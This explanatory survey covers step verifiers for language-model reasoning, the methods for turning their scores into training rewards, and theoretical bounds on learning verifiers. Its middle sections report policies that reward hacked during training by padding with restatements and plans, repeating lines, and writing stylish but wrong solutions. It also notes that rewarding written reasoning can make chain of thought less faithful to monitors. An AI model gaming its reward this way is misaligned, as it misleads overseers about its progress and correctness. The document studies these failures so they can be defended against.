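The main theorem assumes that a final check scores finished texts exactly and that every score for an unfinished text is within a fixed factor of the true value. Under these assumptions, the number of moves in a run grows with the square of the text's length. A run may also stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, so the total computation grows with the cube of the length, though a refinement reduces this to the square. A weaker theorem doesn't need the exact final check and assumes only that the errors are limited on average over the desired outputs. It guarantees that most of those outputs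 remain reasonably likely, but its upper bound on the number of moves grows with the fifth power of the length.

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench don't test these assumptions. A verifier that gives almost no chance to one valid but unusual approach violates the main theorem's condition, however accurate it is elsewhere.

Errors don't build up in the same way if a verifier's scores are consistent, meaning that each score is the exact expected value of some final reward, even the wrong one. Implicit verifiers like those of Yuan and colleagues have this property, but their scores can still be inaccurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, beam search with 100 samples per problem scored 47.5% on MATH500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter implicit verifier and 58.0% with an ordinary step verifier.

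*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* tests VGB on artificial tasks and short texts. On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the intended distribution than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with length. On strings of balanced brackets, it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than most settings of the competing methods. When writing test cases for a Python function, it matched the intended range of lengths better (an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2) but did about as well on the types of object and the number of distinct cases. When writing sentences without the letter "e", it produced more coherent ones, according to GPT-4o-mini. None of the experiments involved mathematical reasoning, and the improvements usually required more computation.

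### How a policy earns step rewards without reasoning better

Unlike search, which can select only from what the base policy already writes, reinforcement learning changes the policy's output. The usual training rule credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. If harmless steps earn positive rewards, a policy can raise its total by adding more of them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a few high-scoring steps can then make up for wrong ones.

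In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking with step verifiers mainly to this adding up of rewards. They propose a method called PURE, which gives credit according to the worst step instead. The table compares the two rules on an invented solution with a wrong calculation.

| Step | Verifier's score | Credit from adding rewards | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
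| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Describe a plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Calculate incorrectly | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| State the answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Adding the rewards makes the restatement and the plan more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. Cheng and colleagues saw this in training, when a policy learned to write only its preliminary thinking and never solve the problem. Setlur and colleagues' policy similarly scored well without making progress, by repeatedly rephrasing the question. Restatements and plans score well with a verifier that checks correctness because they seldom contain anything false.

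Repetition is another way to raise the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary step verifier's scores as the reward. The reward rose quickly, but accuracy fell and the answers became long and repetitive. The researchers measured repetition as the share of two- or three-word sequences that duplicate earlier ones. Repeating one six-word line 100 times would score about 0.99, and the trained model's outputs came close to the maximum of 1.

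In one example, the problem is to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The policy derives the equation it needs to reach the answer, 9 × 9 = 81, but writes "9 · 99" and starts again. It then repeats the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" and ends with line after line of "Let" and "Let9". The step verifier keeps rewarding the solution, although a person would notice at once that it had stopped making progress.

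Reward hacking can also produce wrong solutions that look respectable. The *VeriGate* experiments trained policies on the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. High-scoring wrong solutions tended to have more words and steps than low-scoring ones, and they overused certain stylistic words. In a geometry example, the solution has clear headings and finds the correct radius of the smaller circle but gives the wrong final answer.

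A second verifier can help detect when a policy has exploited the one used in training. On a set of hard problems, solutions by the policy trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the Qwen verifier used in training but only 0.03 from a Math-Shepherd verifier. Solutions by a policy trained with VeriGate, which restricts the use of step scores, averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The comparison is good evidence that the first policy had exploited its verifier. It is weaker evidence that the VeriGate policy reasoned better, because each policy answered less than 2% of these problems correctly.

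### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step verifiers

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, lists step verifiers among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, because labels from models weren't good enough and human labelling is hard to scale. Third, a learned verifier is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the process. The report says step verifiers can help to rank answers or guide a search, but concludes that their benefit didn't justify the computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

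R1 learned mathematics from rewards based mainly on whether its final answers were right. Its success made this the standard approach for problems with an answer key. But the R1 report describes one company's experience with the methods available at the time, and doesn't show that step rewards can't work. Later in 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs that scored whole proofs rather than individual steps.

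### Changing how step scores become rewards

PURE replaces the sum with the lowest score from the current step onwards. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that lowest score, and later steps receive nothing. The method approximates this rule by giving more weight to low scores:

adjusted reward for step i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / (sum of exp(−r_j / T) over all steps j)

With a very small T, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. The training program can then add up rewards as usual.

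Cheng and colleagues trained a step verifier on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding up the raw step rewards made training collapse almost at once. With PURE, the models achieved results similar to models trained on known answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

The worst-step rule removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it can encourage answers that are too short, because each extra step, even a genuine one, is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues found policies that wrote a single step or none, and changed how they compared solutions to prevent this.

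Zhang and colleagues keep the sum but change what each score means. Their verifier estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the first after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the whole solution is right is then

S = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T),

where T is now the number of steps. The reward for each step is the logarithm of its factor, log(1 − h_t). If h is 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10 over four steps, S is 0.34 and the rewards are −0.02, −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11. The third step takes most of the blame. No step can earn more than zero, so repeating a harmless line adds nothing to the total.

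The conditional rewards are also added together, which weakens the claim that adding rewards is itself the problem. A sum is safer when every reward is zero or negative. But taking logarithms of an ordinary verifier's scores wasn't enough, since a policy trained that way reached only 71.4% on MATH500, compared with 77.8% with the conditional rewards. A version of the conditional reward without the logarithm also reached 71.4%.

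The table averages the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two of the six tests have 30 problems and one has 40, so the last column gives the average over the three larger tests. The table also includes PRIME, the implicit method described earlier, for comparison.

| Rewards used in training | Six tests (%) | Three larger tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9 | 46.8 |
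| Worst step (PURE) | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| Conditional | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Known answers only | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| Known answers and PRIME | 44.5 | 50.5 |
| Known answers and worst step (PURE) | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| Known answers and conditional | 49.7 | 55.2 |

Across all six tests, the policy trained on conditional rewards alone beat the one trained on known answers by almost five points, but on the larger tests its lead was only 1.5 points. Much of the difference comes from one 30-problem competition, where the first policy solved 13 problems and the second solved nine. Training with PURE alone did worse than training on known answers here, although Cheng's team had found the two about equal.

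Reinforcement learning with the conditional rewards remained stable and didn't require answers to the problems. But the verifier was trained on Math-Shepherd labels, which depend on an answer key, and its training treats every step of a solution with the right answer as correct.

The conditional verifier also improved beam search. When Qwen2.5-3B generated the solutions and a 1.5-billion-parameter conditional verifier guided the search, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.1% with 4 samples to 63.0% with 100. With an ordinary step verifier, it rose from 51.8% to 58.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, extra samples helped little with either verifier. These results measure the accuracy of the chosen answer, so they don't show whether the conditional verifier avoids the loss of coverage that Yu and colleagues found.

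### Keeping a trusted answer check in charge

Where answers are known, developers can use them to limit the effect of a faulty step verifier. Cheng and colleagues got their best 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests, by supplementing PURE with known answers for just 10% of the training data. But the answer check can fail too, and they found that long, repetitive solutions it had marked correct could make training collapse within five updates.

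*VeriGate* uses the answer check to decide when step scores count. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem. If some are right and some wrong, the method rewards only the final answers, as ordinary group-based training does. If all eight are right, there is nothing more to learn from them. The method uses the step scores only if all eight are wrong, because answer-based rewards can't distinguish between them.

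Groups with no right answer are common. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time gets all eight attempts wrong 43% of the time. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and after one pass through them the share was still 39.9%. On a harder dataset, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

For these groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, then standardises these sums within the group as GRPO does. The paper proves that raising or scaling all the sums in a group by the same amount doesn't change the credit. A policy therefore gains nothing from a stylistic habit that affects every step of every solution equally.

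The proof doesn't rule out padding, which can raise the sum for one solution more than for another. Suppose one solution has four steps and another has eight, and the verifier gives every step 0.9. The sum for the first step is 3.6 in the short solution and 7.2 in the long one, so the first step of the long solution earns more credit even if half of that solution's steps are empty. Using step scores only in groups with no right answer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

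The experiments suggest that the gate matters more than how VeriGate calculates credit. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on six tests, which was 24.8% after training on answers alone.

| How step scores become rewards | Step scores used on every problem (%) | Step scores used only when all answers are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 10.0 | 26.7 |
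| VeriGate's step credit | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The policy trained only on the product of step scores scored 14.2% on MATH500, compared with 39.8% for the one trained on answers. The same reward hardly harmed a policy with 7 billion parameters (61.0% compared with 61.7%). Training updated only a small set of parameters added to the larger policy, which may have limited how far it could change.

VeriGate improves results only modestly. The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one, but their average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the smaller policy's gain came from a single competition test, where it solved about ten more problems. The method leaves most control with the answer check, so it can't be used where no such check exists.

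### Rewarding the reasoning or the submitted solution

Developers and safety researchers read a model's reasoning for signs of mistakes, deception or other unwanted behaviour. If training rewards the written reasoning, the model may learn to write steps that get higher scores from the verifier but are a less faithful record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI (2026) says in *Towards Safety Cases for Frontier AI Training* that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

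Step verifiers can avoid much of this conflict by scoring only the solution a model submits, not its earlier reasoning. A submitted proof is meant to be checked, and its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Rewarding clear, correct steps in the submitted solution makes it easier to check without directly rewarding the private reasoning for its appearance. Training could still change that reasoning indirectly, because the same model writes both. The separation also doesn't help when the concern is the model's motives, since a sound solution may reveal little about them.

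## What can be proved about unseen problems

Unlike a benchmark score, a theorem can cover problems that nobody has tried, provided its assumptions hold. Rohatgi and colleagues' theorems on backtracking take the accuracy of a verifier's scores as given. Other researchers have recently studied how a verifier could learn to be accurate and how many labelled examples it would need.

### Soundness and completeness

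*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that answer yes or no to each step, given the problem and the earlier steps. A verifier accepts a trace if it answers yes to every step; otherwise, its first "no" marks the error. It is sound on a problem if it accepts no faulty trace, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

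The two accuracies in ProcessBench measure something similar, but only on solutions that particular models wrote. Soundness covers every possible faulty trace for a problem, so accepting even one makes the verifier unsound on that problem, however rare the fault is.

### Learning from random labelled traces

Balcan and colleagues' weakest goal is what they call simple verification. The learner sees traces drawn at random from a fixed source, each labelled as correct or with the position of its first error. From a set H of candidate verifiers, it picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. If H contains a perfect verifier, it is enough to have

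m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)]

labelled traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier then makes a mistake on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source.

A candidate with an error rate of at least ε agrees with all m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all m labels is at most |H| · (1 − ε)^m, which is below δ for the m given above.

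With a million candidates, an allowed error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is (13.8 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 369 traces. With a trillion candidates, it rises only to 645. But a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so the bound becomes about 1.6 trillion labelled traces. Real verifiers learn from far less data (PRM800K contains 75,000 traces), so counting candidates doesn't explain why they work.

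A second version of the theorem also covers infinite sets of candidates. It replaces ln |H| with the VC dimension multiplied by log T, where T is the maximum number of steps. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. Because T appears only in a logarithm, raising it from 10 to 1,000 only triples this term.

Both versions of the guarantee apply only to new traces from the same source as the training traces. Suppose 1% of the training traces contain a subtle fault that the verifier always misses, and it makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is then 1%, within the allowed 5%. But a solver whose step is rejected will try another, and may continue until it produces the subtle fault. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback can in this way change the traces it receives. If the training traces came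 from school mathematics, the guarantee also doesn't cover Olympiad proofs or legal arguments.

### Verifiers that reject every faulty trace

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a trustable verifier. On most new problems, it must reject every faulty trace, whichever solver wrote it. The new problems must still come from the same source as the training problems.

In the easier case, each problem has only a few correct traces, and a reference solver supplies them all. The learner treats every step in these traces as a positive example and every other possible step at the same point as a negative one. If a problem has one correct trace of 10 steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point, it yields 10 positive and 9,990 negative examples. A candidate verifier that labels all of these correctly rejects any faulty trace for that problem, because a faulty trace must depart from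 the correct traces at some step. The earlier formula still applies, so 369 training problems are enough for a million candidates.

This argument depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the number of possible steps is finite. If a step is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible steps. Having this many steps hardly changes the required number of problems, but no computer could go through that many negative examples.

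The other assumption is that the reference traces are the only correct ones. In the marble problem, a solver can divide 16 and 64 by 16, halve both four times, or add 9/64 and 7/64, and can word each of these in many ways. A trustable verifier would reject any version missing from the reference set. If there is only one reference trace, one can also use such a verifier to solve the problem, by trying possible first steps until it accepts one, then possible second steps, and so on. With 10 steps and 1,000 options per step, this takes at most 10,000 calls.

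In the harder case, a problem may have many correct traces and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates do. It never accepts a faulty trace, because the perfect verifier is always among them. But it may reject correct traces, and the number of examples that suffices is now

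m ≥ [|H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (η · ε),

where η is the share of a problem's correct traces that the verifier may reject. The table uses a million candidates, ε = 5%, δ = 1% and η = 10%.

| Goal | Training data | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple verifier | Traces labelled with their first error | 369 |
| Trustable verifier, few correct traces | Problems with all their correct traces | 369 |
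| Trustable verifier, many correct traces | Problems with one random correct trace each | 139 million |

The paper proves that the number of examples must grow in proportion to |H|, the number of candidate verifiers, unless the candidates have helpful structure. In the worst case, each candidate rejects its own small group of traces and accepts everything else. A correct trace then rules out only the candidate that rejects it, so the learner needs examples from a large share of the groups.

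Some sets of candidates do have such a structure. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms and each candidate allows a different subset of them, which gives about a million candidates. If the learner allows only the axioms it has seen in correct traces, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

### Learning while the solver adapts

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the same researchers, drops the assumption that problems and traces come from a fixed source. Traces can arrive in any order, including one chosen to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. After each prediction, an expert reveals the first wrong step, if there is one. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it places the error too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake if it places the error too early or reports one that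 doesn't exist.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can take a majority vote among the candidates that have agreed with the expert so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes. If the verifier must never make a soundness mistake, it can be forced to make 999,999 completeness mistakes.

The worst case is again one where each candidate rejects a single trace. A verifier that must never accept a faulty trace has to reject every trace that might be the bad one. A verifier that is allowed one soundness mistake can accept every trace until the expert reveals the bad one, and it makes no other mistakes.

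For other sets of candidates, the paper introduces a measure called the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. It equals the smallest total number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when it may make at most k soundness mistakes. For n candidates, it is at most the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For a million candidates, this gives the following limits:

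| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Allowing a few soundness mistakes usually helps a great deal, but not always. In one infinite set of candidates, the verifier has to learn a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. When d = 10, a learner allowed nine soundness mistakes can keep its total to at most nine mistakes, but if it is allowed only eight, there is no limit on its completeness mistakes.

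### How a verifier can strengthen a weak solver

Suppose a solver writes a correct next step 30% of the time and a problem takes ten steps. On its own, the solver writes a fully correct solution about six times in a million (0.3^10). If a perfect step verifier checks each step and the solver gets up to 20 attempts at it, the chance of failing at a given step is 0.7^20, or 0.08%. The solver then solves the problem 99.2% of the time, using about 33 candidate steps on average.

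If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, the solver needs about 3.7 attempts per step instead of 3.3. But if it wrongly accepts 1% of faulty steps, about a fifth of the finished solutions contain an error, assuming the mistakes are independent.

*Verify to Amplify* proves a version of this for a learned verifier. The solver and verifier work through training problems together. When they finish a solution, an expert checks it and corrects the verifier if it accepted a wrong step. When they run out of attempts, the expert checks the verifier's decisions and corrects its first mistake. The method then uses a second set of problems to choose among the versions of the verifier from training.

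On new problems from the same source, the combined system either writes a solution or answers "I don't know". With high probability over the training data, it satisfies

share of wrong solutions ≤ ε_s

share of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

Here γ is the share of problems on which the solver has at least a minimum chance of writing a correct next step. The terms ε_s and ε_c depend on the limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. If the verifier never makes soundness mistakes, ε_s = 0. If several solvers work together, only one of them needs to be good enough at each step.

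The verifier has to train on situations that its own decisions create. In the paper's counterexample, the solver turns to a hidden wrong step after the verifier rejects a correct one. This never happens in records of the solver working with a perfect verifier, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. A verifier trained on such records must either reject many correct steps or have a soundness error of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of records. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, the two errors are about 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

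The solver in this theorem can react to rejections, but its underlying behaviour stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes that behaviour, so the guarantee for the combined system no longer applies. The limit on the verifier's mistakes would still hold if an expert kept correcting it throughout training.

### A bound for verifiers trained on formal proofs

The guarantees above don't cover a change of subject without new expert feedback. *VeriBound* attempts this for verifiers like those of Kamoi and colleagues, which train on formally checked steps and then judge ordinary reasoning. It bounds the expected error on ordinary tasks by the sum of six terms:

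| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Training error | The verifier's average loss on the formally labelled steps |
| Δ | The share of steps that the formal tool labels wrongly |
| D | The distance between the training and test steps |
| 2 · D · Lip | The same distance, multiplied by how sharply the verifier's score can change between similar steps |
| √[(KL + ln(4√m/δ)) / 2m] | How far training moved the verifier from a starting distribution chosen in advance, relative to the number of examples m |
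| 2 · ℜ | How easily verifiers of this type can fit random labels |

More data can shrink the last two terms, and a reliable proof checker keeps Δ close to zero, so the result depends mainly on D, the total variation distance. D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of steps. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same step.

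Nearly all the training steps are written in formal notation, but almost no steps in an ordinary solution are. The distance D is therefore close to 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The theorem would need a measure of distance that treats a formal deduction and its English equivalent as similar.

The published values are no more informative. At D = 0.30, the paper gives a bound of 0.252, but the bound is the sum of D and other terms that can't be negative, so it should be at least 0.30. Removing the D term should lower the bound, but the paper reports that the gap between the bound and the measured error grows from 2.3 to 3.7. The paper gives no method for estimating D, so these figures can't be taken as a test of the theorem.

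A small D would not be enough on its own, because D compares only the texts of the steps. The proof also needs the same step to have the same label in both settings. Kamoi and colleagues' verifier, for example, marked down a harmless rounding that a formal proof would not allow. If the standard of correctness changes, the bound can fail even when the steps are identical.

### Whether step labels are easier to learn from

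Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether a learner needs fewer examples if it sees a reward for every step instead of only the total. Their method uses the totals to fit a reward for each step, choosing the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals. For a new policy, the error in its estimated average reward is, up to a constant, at most

T^(3/2) · √[C · ln(|R|/δ) / n],

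where T is the number of steps, n the number of traces and R the set of possible reward functions, which must contain the true one.

The coverage condition is that C must be finite. C is the largest value, over all situations and actions, of the new policy's probability of reaching that situation and taking that action, divided by the same probability under the policy that produced the data. Learning from step rewards requires the same kind of coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that grow as a power of T. Under their bound, the required number of traces can grow with T³, which is a million for 100 steps, though a tighter bound may be possible.

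Errors in the fitted step rewards can't simply cancel out. Suppose two routes lead into a situation and two lead out, and the fitted totals are right for all four combinations. Then the fitted rewards can't be too high on one route in and correct on the other, because no single adjustment on the way out would fix both totals.

This argument depends on different sequences of steps leading to the same situation. That doesn't happen in ordinary text generation, where the situation is everything written so far. Suppose each of ten steps offers two options, the data policy picks evenly between them, and the new policy always picks the first. C is 2 if situations don't record earlier choices, but it rises to 2^10, or 1,024, if they contain the whole text, and then doubles with every further step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token generation, their condition essentially becomes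 coverage of whole traces. Outcome labels may still be no worse than step labels, but the guarantees for both become very weak.

The theorem also defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. An answer key doesn't measure that sum, since it gives the marble solution full marks. The result is therefore about earning the highest total reward, and doesn't show that a verifier can learn from final answers to find the wrong step.

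Jia and colleagues also prove that using any policy's exact advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy, while using Q-values may not. This result is about the outcome of training if it finds the best policy, whereas Setlur and colleagues' prover theorem is about how much a single update helps.

### Which failures the theorems cover

Ordinary benchmarks miss a failure in which a solver keeps changing its reasoning until the verifier accepts it. The work on trustable and online verifiers covers this failure and explains why wrongly accepting a step can be much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

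The main theorems assume that every label is correct and that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect. The basic algorithms permanently discard any candidate that disagrees with a label. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect verifier agrees with all 369 labels in the first example only about 2% of the time. Balcan and colleagues (2025) also consider the case where no candidate is perfect and the learner is measured against the best one available, but this doesn't correct the systematic mistakes in rollout and judge labels.

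The theorem about strengthening a solver also rules out padding by assuming that any correct partial solution can be completed in the remaining steps. In practice, the expert must therefore check for progress as well as validity. The framework doesn't allow for self-correction either, because it counts a trace with a wrong step as faulty even if the solver later withdraws that step.

Only the mistake bounds for online learning hold for an arbitrary sequence of new problems, and they require an expert who can identify the first wrong step after every prediction. On problems too hard for experts to check, the verifier would receive no corrections, and its past performance would not limit how many mistakes it could make.
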